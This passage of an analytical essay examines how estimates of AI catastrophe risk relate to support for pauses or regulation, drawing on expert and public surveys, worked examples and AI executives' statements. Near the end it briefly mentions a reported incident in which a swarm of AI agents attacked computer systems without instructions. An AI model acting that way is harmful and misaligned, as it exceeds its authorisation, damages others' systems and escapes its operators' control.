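The median estimate among safety specialists is high partly because many people take up the work after concluding that the risk is high, as the summit's organisers acknowledged. A critic of the survey estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety, and others thought some of the field's strongest dissenters, such as campaigners for a pause, might be missing.

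Small differences in who answers a survey can change the results considerably. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a 2021 survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett of people working in AI safety and governance. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, and answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. A separate survey of 44 researchers around the same time, many of them from the same organisations, found a median of 30% for a narrower set of catastrophes. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in that survey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its pessimism, and their median was 70%. The others who named an employer still had a median of 26%, so the institute's staff don't explain the whole difference. The answer format may explain some of it, because Carlier and colleagues offered fourteen answer options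 below 10%.

Selection also affects the link between risk estimates and policy preferences. Astral Codex Ten reports that the median risk estimate in the Carlier survey would have been about 25% without a directed effort to prevent catastrophe, so these specialists thought such efforts would cut the risk by more than half. People who put the risk at 50% but think nothing can be done about it have little reason to enter the field or support a pause. Their absence should make the link stronger among safety specialists than in the general population.

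The other effect weakens the link between P(doom) and policy preferences. Suppose one person in five thinks catastrophe likely, one in five, independently, distrusts AI companies, and either view is enough to make someone want the companies restrained. In the whole population, everyone with a high estimate wants restraint, compared with 20% of everyone else, so P(doom) is a good predictor. If only people with at least one of these views go into AI safety, everyone in the field wants restraint, and a specialist's P(doom) doesn't help predict their policy preference. Real career choices are messier, but a specialist with a low estimate probably does have some other reason for working in the field.

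### A question FRI could add

FRI probably leaves out policy preferences because it designed LEAP around verifiable forecasts, to see whose predictions turn out best, and preferences can't be scored against events. Participants' time was not the obstacle, since FRI's economic survey took an average of eight hours and paid the experts $100 an hour. Asking for both forecasts and preferences might also tempt panelists to adjust their forecasts to suit their politics. Since the same people return each month, FRI could reduce that problem by asking for the forecast in one wave and the preferred policy in another.

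FRI could ask the 339 experts what pace of AI progress they want. If their answers had a correlation of 0.3 with their estimates of catastrophe, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.20 to 0.39, which is narrow enough to be useful. FRI could also test whether the difference between a panelist's estimates for rapid and slow progress predicts the preferred pace better than either estimate alone. It should if people favor a slowdown because they expect it to make AI safer.

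The closest published evidence linking safety specialists' risk estimates to their policy preferences so far appears to be Field's, which covers only about seven specialists and uses agreement with a statement in place of a probability. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks by the probability and severity of harm and judged which actors were most responsible for dealing with them. These judgments don't show which policies the experts prefer, since an expert who holds AI developers responsible may want them to regulate themselves or may want a government to shut them down.

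## The general public: risk beliefs and other predictors of support for restraint

There are far more surveys of the public about AI than of researchers or forecasters, but pollsters mostly publish totals. Two academic studies analysed how each person's views on risk relate to their views on regulation. Both asked about risk in words rather than probabilities, and neither asked about a pause, so they show only whether people who see AI as more dangerous want more regulation. Some polls also break down their results by job worries, expected benefits and party.

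### A survey in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 people in each country. Respondents answered three questions about AI on seven-point scales:

- whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to human society, from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk"
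- how predictable its consequences are
- whether they agree that AI requires regulation

Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28, a little above "somewhat agree". It ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

Perceived risk correlated only weakly with support for regulation (r = 0.11), so the two answers share about 1% of their variation. People who found AI's consequences unpredictable were, if anything, slightly less supportive (r = -0.07). Willingness to work with other countries on global problems, even at some cost to national sovereignty, was a better predictor than either (r = 0.23). Part of that correlation may come from the agree-or-disagree format that both questions used.

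Noise probably lowers the correlation with risk, because about 39% of respondents failed a check of whether they read questions to the end. But if the two questions had the reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 from the earlier example, the true correlation would be only about 0.19.

Differences between countries may also lower it. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and also the most in favor of regulating it. Pooling the seven countries mixes that pattern with any link within each country.

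Lundgren and Tallberg's regression avoids this problem by estimating the gap in support between people who differ in one respect but have the same country, age, education and so on. The table gives these gaps in points on the seven-point scale.

| Respondent | Compared with | Difference in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as more of a risk | Sees AI as more of an opportunity | +0.63 |
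| Sees AI as neither | Sees AI as more of an opportunity | -0.21 |
| High education | Low education | +0.66 |
| High income | Low income | +0.62 |
| Aged 65 or over | Aged 18-34 | +0.60 |
| Answered three factual questions about AI correctly | Missed at least one | +0.26 |
| High confidence in technology companies | Low confidence | +0.13 |
| High confidence in government | Low confidence | +0.12 |
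| Left-wing | Centrist | +0.09 |
| Right-wing | Centrist | -0.04 |
| Woman | Man | +0.01 |

People who saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity were more supportive of regulation. The difference was 0.63 points (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.78), or about 0.4 standard deviations, which is about as large as the gap between people with a degree and people with little schooling. The differences by confidence in companies, confidence in government, political views and gender could be due to chance. All the characteristics in the model together accounted for only 15% of the variation in support.

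Support was lowest among people who chose the midpoint of the risk question, "neither an opportunity nor a risk". Some of them probably have no view on AI and choose the middle of every scale, including the one about regulation. Others may expect both great benefits and great harm, a view that doesn't fit well on a scale from opportunity to risk. Because support dips in the middle, a correlation understates the gap in support between the two ends of the scale. That gap is still modest. If a third of respondents fell into each of the three risk groups, the differences in the table would produce a correlation of about 0.16.

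### Which rules people want

Lundgren and Tallberg then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people compare proposals whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology companies would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

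Changing a proposal's purpose from innovation to safety raised its chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points. Putting companies in charge lowered it by 2.9 points, and making the rules international raised it by 2.9. Purpose could not affect the choice in the roughly 43% of pairs where both proposals had the same one. In the other pairs, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 61% of the time.

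The preference for safety varied much more between countries than between uses of AI. The effect was 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany, 17 in the United States, 14 in South Africa and 9 in Brazil. In India (3 points) and China (1 point), it was small enough to be due to chance.

People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety to innovation by a substantially wider margin than people who saw it as an opportunity, as Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted before the survey. Perceived risk was less strongly related to views on who should write the rules or whether they should be international. The preference for safety was also stronger among people who found AI unpredictable, although they were slightly less likely than others to agree that AI requires regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly assigned the proposals people saw but not their beliefs about risk, so the difference between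 risk groups is only a correlation.

People who are more supportive of regulation in general can have a weaker preference for safety. People with more education or income tended to support regulation more, but among those with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, the preference for safety was 8.5 percentage points weaker than among people with none of these. Agreeing that "AI requires regulation" is therefore a poor measure of how much someone wants to restrain AI. On average, respondents even rated proposals to strengthen innovation above the midpoint of the scale, though such rules are meant to speed up AI. None of the proposals would have slowed or stopped AI development.

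### Fear of losing control

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses German survey data that include a belief much closer to catastrophe, the fear that AI will become uncontrollable. In June 2023, interviewers telephoned a representative sample of 1,506 people aged 14 or over on behalf of the German government's press office. Of these, 40% strongly agreed that they had this fear, and 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. The survey also asked whether the European Union's planned AI rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough.

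Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network to study how these answers are related. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which an arrow from one answer to another means that the probabilities for the second depend on the first. Answers with no arrow between them can still be related, but only through other answers.

In their network, one arrow runs from fear of uncontrollable AI to people's view of the EU rules, and another runs from that view to support for legal requirements. No arrow runs directly from fear to support. The table gives the network's probabilities for each level of fear. Its last column combines the share of people holding each view of the EU rules with the level of support among people who hold it.

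| Fears AI will become uncontrollable | EU rules not strict enough | EU rules too strict | Wants legal requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agrees | 48% | 9% | 91% |
| Somewhat agrees | 28% | 11% | 90% |
| Somewhat disagrees | 14% | 14% | 89% |
| Strongly disagrees | 17% | 20% | 88% |

People who strongly feared losing control of AI were almost three times as likely to want stricter EU rules as people who strongly rejected the fear, but only about three percentage points more likely to want legal requirements at all. Support for legal requirements had little room to vary because 90% of people favored them. Fear accounts for about 9% of the variation in whether people called the EU rules not strict enough, a moderate correlation of about 0.3. This is one of the few published figures that connect a belief about losing control of AI with a policy preference in the same members of the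 public.

The paper's figures can make the links look much stronger than they are. Cremaschi and colleagues report that people's view of the EU rules explains 32.9% of the variance in support for legal requirements, against 13.4% for voting intention, 12.3% for having recently seen AI in the media and 0.4% for fear of uncontrollable AI. But support was 93% among people who called the EU rules not strict enough, 92% among those who called them appropriate and 73% among those who called them too strict. These differences account for only about 4.5% of the variation in people's answers. The 32.9% appears to be a share of the variation that the network can predict, which is only about a seventh of the total.

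By the same measure, fear of uncontrollable AI accounts for 87.7% of the predictable part of people's views on the EU rules, though that part is again small. The survey also asked whether AI developments were a risk or an opportunity, much as Lundgren and Tallberg did. Answers to that question account for only 1.7% of the predictable part for the EU rules and 0.0% for support for legal requirements. A specific fear of losing control still predicted the wish for stricter rules far better than a general sense that AI is risky.

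General questions about risk probably predict poorly because they combine very different worries. When the German interviewers asked people who saw AI as a risk to explain why, the answers fell into five themes: jobs, loss of control, misuse and weak regulation, data and misinformation, and uncertainty about the effects on society. Someone who worries about data leaks and someone who expects human extinction could both call AI "always a risk" in the seven-country survey, so that survey's results don't show how well P(doom) predicts policy preferences. Fear of uncontrollable AI is closer to P(doom), but it isn't an estimate of extinction either, because a person can strongly fear something they think is unlikely.

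The German study has other weaknesses. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU rules, so many who called them too lax may have been expressing a general unease about AI, which would inflate the link with fear. The arrows also don't establish causation. The researchers required demographic and political variables to come first, and an arrow from fear to the view of the rules can fit the data as well as its reverse. People may fear a loss of control because they think the rules are weak.

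A CBS News poll from September 2026 could provide a similar comparison for the United States. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These overall results don't show whether the people who worried were the ones who wanted a slowdown. Comparing the preferred pace of worried and unworried people would require treating slowing and stopping separately, as in the earlier example based on Quinnipiac's question.

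### Job losses

Worry about jobs is another possible reason for wanting restraint. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) describes a survey of 2,500 adults conducted from 16 to 19 March. More people wanted the government to restrict the use of AI than to promote it, and those who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely than others to want restrictions. This finding links answers given by the same respondents, but CBS News does not give the size of the difference. The question was also about the use of AI, and a person who wants to keep AI out of call centers may not want to stop the development of better systems.

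In an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,549 adult citizens from 9 to 11 May, people who were more worried about AI replacing jobs were more pessimistic about its long-term effects on society (YouGov, 2026). Among those who were very worried that AI would replace jobs they and their families depend on, 74% were pessimistic, compared with 48% of those who were somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those who were not worried at all. The 39-point gap between the most and least worried groups corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.28 between worry about jobs and pessimism.

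The gap is in pessimism, though, not in support for restraint. The poll's closest question to a policy one was about the pace of AI. Overall, 71% thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace was right and 2% thought it too slow (Economist/YouGov, 2026). Since 51% were very or somewhat worried about jobs, these totals are consistent with anywhere from 43% to 100% of the worried thinking AI was moving too fast.

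YouGov's age breakdown casts some doubt on whether job worries are the main reason people want slower progress. Adults under 30 were the most likely to worry about jobs their families rely on (60% were very or somewhat worried), but only 64% of them thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of people aged 65 or over. Retired people have little reason to fear for their own jobs, so many of them must have other reasons for disliking the pace. Worry about jobs could still predict views on pace within each age group.

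Who worries about jobs can also depend on whose jobs a question mentions. In a CBS News poll of 2,064 adults later in May, most people of all ages expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but younger people were relatively less likely to expect this (CBS News, 2026). Young Americans thus worried more than older ones about their own jobs but were less pessimistic about jobs nationally. An analyst comparing fear of unemployment with fear of catastrophe has to choose between these measures.

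Some questions can't separate the two motives. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers and eight in ten want it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. At least six in ten must therefore want both, so most people who hold one view also hold the other. To find out which concern predicts support for a pause, a survey would have to ask people to rank the two concerns or rate how strongly they hold each.

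### Expected benefits

Expected benefits may predict policy preferences as well as expected harms do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports that 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% expected a negative one. In its cross-tabulation, people who expected very negative effects were 40 percentage points more likely than those who expected very positive effects to think the government had done too little to regulate AI. This is the widest gap in a policy answer here, partly because it compares only the two extremes.

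Hopes and fears about AI are so closely related that it is hard to tell which matters more. In the German survey, 64% of people who strongly disagreed that AI would make everyday life easier strongly feared losing control of it, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed. In the May Economist/YouGov poll, 55% of people who thought AI was likely to bring economic gains for everyone were optimistic about its long-term effects, while 69% of those who thought this unlikely were pessimistic. An analysis that includes only fear will attribute some of the effect of low hopes to fear.

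Lundgren and Tallberg's question about risk deliberately combines AI's benefits and dangers in one scale. A person can move toward the "risk" end because they have become more afraid of AI or because they no longer expect much from it. Separate questions about the size of the benefits and dangers would show which change is associated with more support for restraint.

### Distrust of companies

Distrust of AI companies is widespread enough to be a serious rival explanation for support for restraint. Gallup found in 2026 that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, and in a May poll by CBS News/YouGov (2026), 78% thought AI companies were seeking more power for themselves. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked survey respondents who should determine how advanced AI develops, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organizations,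 government regulators and independent scientific organizations.

In the seven-country survey, people with less confidence in technology companies tended to see AI as riskier (r = -0.37), but confidence in companies was almost unrelated to support for regulation (r = 0.04). In the regression, people with high confidence in companies were slightly more supportive of regulation, although the difference could be due to chance. One possible reason for the weak link with regulation is that people who distrust companies often distrust governments too (r = 0.44 between confidence in the two), and someone who trusts neither has less reason to expect regulation to help.

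Distrust was more useful for predicting who people wanted to write the rules. In the conjoint experiment, people with high confidence in technology companies slightly preferred government rules, while people with low confidence preferred them more strongly. So distrust may matter a great deal when people choose between voluntary commitments and a law, but much less for whether they want AI regulated.

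### Gender and party

Gender predicted almost nothing in these surveys. Women and men differed by 0.01 points in support for regulation across the seven countries. In CBS News' May poll, 65% of both women and men expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

Political views predicted little in the seven-country survey, where Lundgren and Tallberg classified people by their opinions on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibility for citizens. In Germany, 94% of people who intended to vote for left-wing parties wanted legal requirements for AI, compared with 88% of those who favored right-wing parties. American results vary far more from question to question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers beliefs about how serious the risks are. YouGov (2026), a poll that ended on 1 June, repeated the question about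 pace. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) asked about strict regulation.

| Answer | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | CBS News/YouGov, May | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February-March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
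| AI is moving too fast | YouGov, early May | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, late May | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI should be strictly regulated | Rutgers, August | 62% | 57% | 5 |

Democrats and Republicans disagreed much more about how dangerous AI is than about its pace or whether to regulate it strictly. A moderately strong link between risk beliefs and policy preferences would produce this pattern. Suppose that support for strict regulation is 30 percentage points higher among people who consider AI's risks very serious than among everyone else, whatever their party. Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to see very serious risks, so the party gap in support for strict regulation would be about 7 points. The observed gaps on pace and strict regulation are between 5 and 9 points. The surveys took place in different months with different samples, so this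 calculation only checks whether the figures are compatible and doesn't estimate the strength of the link.

Risk beliefs probably don't explain all of the party gap on the question about what the government has done. That gap is 24 points, as wide as the gap in risk beliefs, so they could account for all of it only if everyone who saw very serious risks, and nobody else, thought the government had done too little. Democrats are probably also judging a Republican administration. The gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 between party and the answer, slightly below the German figure for fear of losing control. For the question about strict regulation, the correlation with party is only about 0.05.

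Partisan differences in views of AI can also reverse without a matching change in policy preferences. Rutgers reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation, and support was 5 points higher among Democrats, by then the less confident party. If confidence in AI strongly determined policy preferences, a reversal of this size should have opened a larger gap.

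Party may matter more for a pause that depends on an international agreement. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of registered voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulating AI and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and six in ten Republicans favored acting alone. Similarly, in the seven-country survey, individuals' willingness to cooperate internationally predicted their support for regulation better than perceived risk did. People who are equally afraid of AI could therefore disagree about a treaty to pause it because they differ in how willing they are to cooperate with other countries.

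## People whose estimate and policy preference point different ways

An estimate of the danger is only the first of four premises in the argument for a policy:

1. On the current course, AI will cause a catastrophe with probability *p*.
2. The policy would lower that probability.
3. Other developers and countries would comply, or it wouldn't matter if they didn't.
4. The reduction in risk is worth what the policy costs.

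A survey question about P(doom) covers only the first premise. Someone who gives a very high *p* can still reject any of the other three premises, and someone who gives a low *p* can accept all three.

### Anna at 2% and Ben at 30%

Suppose Anna puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2%. She thinks a one-year pause would halve that risk, that the few companies able to build the most powerful systems would all comply, and that little would be lost by waiting a year. She supports the pause because she thinks removing one percentage point of risk is worth the delay.

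Ben puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 30%. He opposes a pause because he expects only American companies to take part, which he thinks would let a less careful developer abroad take the lead and raise the risk to 35%. He would oppose it even if it had no other drawbacks.

A pollster who recorded only P(doom) and support for a pause would find that Ben, the more worried of the two, opposes it. Their estimates don't explain the disagreement. If Anna raised hers to Ben's 30% and kept her other beliefs, she would support the pause more strongly, and if Ben lowered his to her 2% but still thought a pause would raise the risk, he would still oppose it.

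Ben may well want a different kind of pause. Suppose he thinks one that every country observed would cut the risk from 30% to 15%. If *c* is the probability that the others comply, the risk he expects after his own country commits to a pause is:

15% × *c* + 35% × (1 − *c*)

This is below 30% whenever *c* is above 25%. If Ben thinks the others have a one in three chance of complying, he should support the pause, as long as the cost is small. His answer to a pollster may therefore depend on whether the question mentions an international agreement.

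Other countries' compliance with a pause matters less to a country that is far ahead. A country with a two-year lead could pause for one year and still be in front. People who disagree about the size of the American lead over China could therefore disagree about a one-sided pause even if they give the same P(doom).

The second premise can also fail when there is no foreign rival. Amodei (2026) argued in the January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that regulations often backfire or worsen the problem they are meant to solve, especially when the technology is changing quickly. Someone who thinks a badly written law would push research into less careful hands could oppose the law because they take the danger seriously.

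### How much the benefits are worth

The fourth premise depends on how much good people expect from AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked how much extinction risk an imaginary planner acting for all of humanity would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. They found that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk, and might give up the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. But if wealth can improve life without limit, a rich enough future could outweigh the chance of extinction, although the planner would still pay a lot for safety.

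A simplified choice between building advanced AI and never building it shows why the limit matters. Let life without advanced AI be worth 1, life with it be worth *B* if all goes well, and extinction be worth 0. Building it is the better gamble when:

(1 − *p*) × *B* > 1, or *p* < 1 − 1/*B*

Someone who thinks AI would make life 5% better should refuse any risk above about 5%, while someone who thinks it would make life twice as good should accept any risk up to 50%. Two people who both estimate a 10% risk could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. The formula leaves out future generations, and people who care about them would consider extinction far worse than their own deaths.

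### How consistent people can produce a weak correlation

If people disagree about the other premises, P(doom) can predict their policy preferences poorly even if everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose equal numbers of people put the risk at 1%, 10% and 30%. At each level, a third think a pause would halve the risk, a third think it would change nothing, and a third think, as Ben does, that it would raise the risk by a sixth. Everyone supports the pause if they expect it to cut the risk by at least one percentage point. The table gives the risk each group expects under a pause.

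| Risk without a pause | Pause halves the risk | Pause changes nothing | Pause raises the risk by a sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5%, opposes | 1%, opposes | 1.2%, opposes |
| 10% | 5%, supports | 10%, opposes | 11.7%, opposes |
| 30% | 15%, supports | 30%, opposes | 35%, opposes |

The correlation between P(doom) and support for the pause is only 0.28, so P(doom) accounts for about 8% of the variation in support. The pause is as popular among people who say 10% as among those who say 30%. Support has a correlation of 0.85 with how much people expect the pause to reduce risk, and an analyst who knew that expected reduction could predict every answer.

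### Support for restraint among people with low estimates

The American public in April 2023 is a good example of people who gave low estimates but favored restraint. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, polled 2,444 adults online a few weeks after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and adjusted the results to match the US population. The figures are dated, since ChatGPT was then less than five months old.

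| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Most likely cause of human extinction | AI 4%, nuclear war 42% |
| Extinction from AI within 10 years | At least moderately likely: 9% |
| Extinction from AI within 50 years | At least moderately likely: 22% |
| Overall effect of AI | More good than harm 48%, more harm than good 31% |
| Pause on some kinds of AI research | Support 51%, oppose 25% |
| Federal agency to regulate AI, like the one for drugs | Yes 70%, no 21% |

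These are separate totals, but they are far enough apart to show that many people gave a low estimate and still supported restraint. Even if all of the 22% who thought extinction within 50 years at least moderately likely supported the pause, another 29% of adults, more than half of the pause's supporters, must have supported it without thinking extinction that likely. By the same calculation, at least 48% of adults wanted a federal regulator without thinking extinction that likely.

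The 4% figure is weaker evidence of low estimates because respondents could name only one cause. Someone who gave nuclear war a 12% chance and AI a 10% chance would have named nuclear war. The 48% who expected more good than harm and the 51% who supported a pause add up to 99%, so they could have been entirely different people. But at least 18% of adults must have both expected more good than harm and wanted a federal regulator.

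Rethink Priorities also analyzed individual answers, estimating how support for each policy varied with one belief about AI while holding constant people's other beliefs and characteristics such as age, sex and party. People who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were more supportive of a pause, even compared with people who worried as much and expected as much harm. The link with support for a federal regulator was also positive but not reliable. One reason may be that an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration would check products one at a time, which appeals to people worried about ordinary harms but may seem inadequate to people worried about extinction.

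Comparisons between groups in the same poll suggest that other motives can outweigh beliefs about catastrophe. Older people were less likely to think AI might cause extinction, yet the oldest age group was the most supportive of a pause. Women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, but men were about one and a half times as likely to oppose a pause. Women also expected more harm from AI in general, which may explain why they were less likely to oppose one.

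Surveys have found several of these other motives, including distrust of companies and fear of misuse. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March 2026 that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, with the youngest adults the most pessimistic. Respondents were also concerned about AI's use in politics and by the military. None of these concerns requires a belief about extinction, so a person who gives extinction a probability of zero might still want a pause to give workers time to retrain, or to give Congress time to write rules for AI in political advertising.

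People who expect little from AI also have less to lose from a pause. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes Blue Rose Research polling of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, which found that they did not consider Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. As the formula with *B* implies, someone who doesn't want that future can support a pause to prevent even a very small risk. But most people probably think a pause would mean giving up some benefits. A September CBS News poll found Americans optimistic about AI's scientific advances but concerned about jobs.

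### High estimates and low priority

Conversely, in The Argument's 2026 poll of registered voters, only about 7% of those who thought human extinction from AI was likely ranked AI among their two most important issues, compared with about 5% of the rest.

These shares come from subtracting rounded percentages, which magnifies the rounding error. The 27% who thought extinction likely could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% who thought so without ranking AI highly could be 24.5% to 25.5%, so between 1% and 3% could have done both. If 1% did, the voters who expected extinction were only about half as likely as the rest to rank AI highly (4% compared with 7%). If 3% did, they were more than twice as likely (11% compared with 4%). In either case, roughly nine in ten or more of them ranked two other issues higher.

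The magazine's headline described these voters as people who "don't care", which overstates their answers. A voter who ranked two other issues above AI may still want a pause. Voters may also choose issues on which the candidates differ, and they have little reason to vote on AI if the candidates agree on it or neither mentions it.

Timing may explain part of the gap. The Argument didn't report a deadline in its extinction question, so some of the 27% may have been thinking of the distant future. In the Rethink Priorities poll, more than twice as many people thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years as within 10. People who expect a disaster in the 2070s could reasonably be more concerned about current problems, such as paying rent.

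Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. Jain compared it to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls showed that ending it was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly this would hurt Republicans until it happened. Jain's account fits the magazine's finding that voters opposed automation bans in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

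Other polls suggest AI's low priority may not last. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other over the previous year. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. If it does, the share of worried voters who rank it highly could rise sharply without any change in their estimates or preferred policies.

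To count the people who expect a catastrophe but oppose restraint, researchers have to ask the same respondents about both. Politico's question about trading American leadership for safety could have helped, but the published results are only totals. The German survey from June 2023 comes closer. In it, 9% of those who strongly feared uncontrollable AI thought the planned European rules were too strict. They made up less than 4% of the whole sample, so outright opposition from the most fearful seems to have been rare there. But the rules were moderate, and a pause would probably have met more resistance.

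### Company heads who state high estimates and keep building

The heads of some AI companies have publicly given high estimates of the danger while building the technology themselves. They illustrate how a person's actions can conflict with their estimate, but they are too few, and have too much money at stake, to show how common this is.

In July 2023, Amodei put the risk of AI going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%" and guessed that things would go really well (Fortune, 2023). By September 2025, he was giving a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched his own AI company, xAI, less than six months later (Fortune, 2023). In October 2024, while raising billions for xAI, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10-20% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, 2024).

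Musk has given at least two reasons for building AI. When he introduced xAI, he described its approach as the safest way to build AI, Fortune (2023) reported, which implies that the risk is lower if he takes part. After a product launch in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Axios reported the remark alongside his estimate of up to 20%. This second reason has little to do with lowering the risk, and would make sense only if he thinks seeing what happens is worth the risk.

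Amodei's reasons closely match the premises. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which concerns compliance, and that the benefits are great, which concerns what a pause would give up. He also believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

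In the same essay, Amodei rejects the idea of a "fixed, random probability of disaster", because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He argues that Anthropic can make the risk from the whole industry smaller than it would be without the company, by showing others how to build AI carefully. If so, whether he should build AI depends on how the risk with Anthropic compares with the risk without it, rather than on his 25% alone. If the risk with Anthropic were 25%, building would be the safer choice if the risk without it were 27%, but not if it were 20%. Critics mostly dispute that Anthropic lowers the risk, arguing that another competitor speeds up the race.

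His view of slowing down has changed, although his latest reported estimate (10-25%) is close to his 2023 one. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September appeal (Amodei, 2026), argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because current models provide so much to study. That is a change in the second premise. But he also cites faster progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being told to, and both could have raised his private estimate.

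Under the September plan, companies would slow down rather than halt, and much of the plan is about making others comply. Outside evaluators inside the companies would check that they keep their commitments, democratic governments would help the companies coordinate, and the United States would seek an understanding with authoritarian countries. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed the call to slow down (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). A chief executive who expects the others to slow down too gives up much less than one who slows down alone.

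Building AI is also an action rather than a policy preference. A chief executive could want a law that stops every company but keep building until it passes, to avoid being the only one to stop. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that it wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work so that safety research and institutions could catch up. A company can want that option and still oppose a pause now.

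Colleagues with similar views of the danger can act differently. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but he stayed. He may think safety research inside the company does more good than leaving would, and Coxon may think the reverse. Their estimates alone would not have predicted which of them would leave.

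### Unmeasured premises or numbers that never guided a decision

These mismatches have two plausible explanations. People may reason consistently from premises that surveys don't measure, as Anna and Ben do. Or they may never have meant the number to guide a decision, so it doesn't need to fit their policy views.

Amodei's arguments support the first explanation, because he states the missing premises and says what would change his mind. But someone who earns billions from building AI has a strong motive to find reasons to build it, and he would probably offer the same arguments if the money had led him to them. The individual answers that Rethink Priorities analyzed are better evidence because ordinary respondents have no such stake. Their belief in extinction predicted support for a pause even after accounting for their general expectations of harm, which would be surprising if the belief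 were only a way of complaining about AI.

There is also good evidence for the second explanation. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, a blog post about Hubinger's figure, software engineer Gold (2026) objects that no field has a track record of predicting an extinction caused by AI, so a percentage implies expertise that nobody has. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who puts the risk at 10-20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess" (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

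A wild guess can still guide a decision, as when people guess the chance of rain and take an umbrella. Hinton may mean that the true figure could be far from 15%, and such uncertainty is itself a reason for caution. How people use their estimates is stronger evidence that some aren't meant as inputs to decisions.

In September 2025, Amodei paired his 25% estimate with a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". The two add up to 100%, which leaves no room for an AI future that is merely good, mixed or disappointing. He had also said that he hates the term P(doom). The numbers probably express great hope and serious fear, so an analyst who used the 25% in a calculation would be treating a figure of speech as a forecast.

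The FRI experiment among college graduates found something similar on a much larger scale. The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 2% by a factor of 600,000 when the institute changed the answer format and gave examples of rare events. Anyone who had used the 2% to choose between a pause and faster progress would have had to reconsider, but probably few respondents had used it that way.

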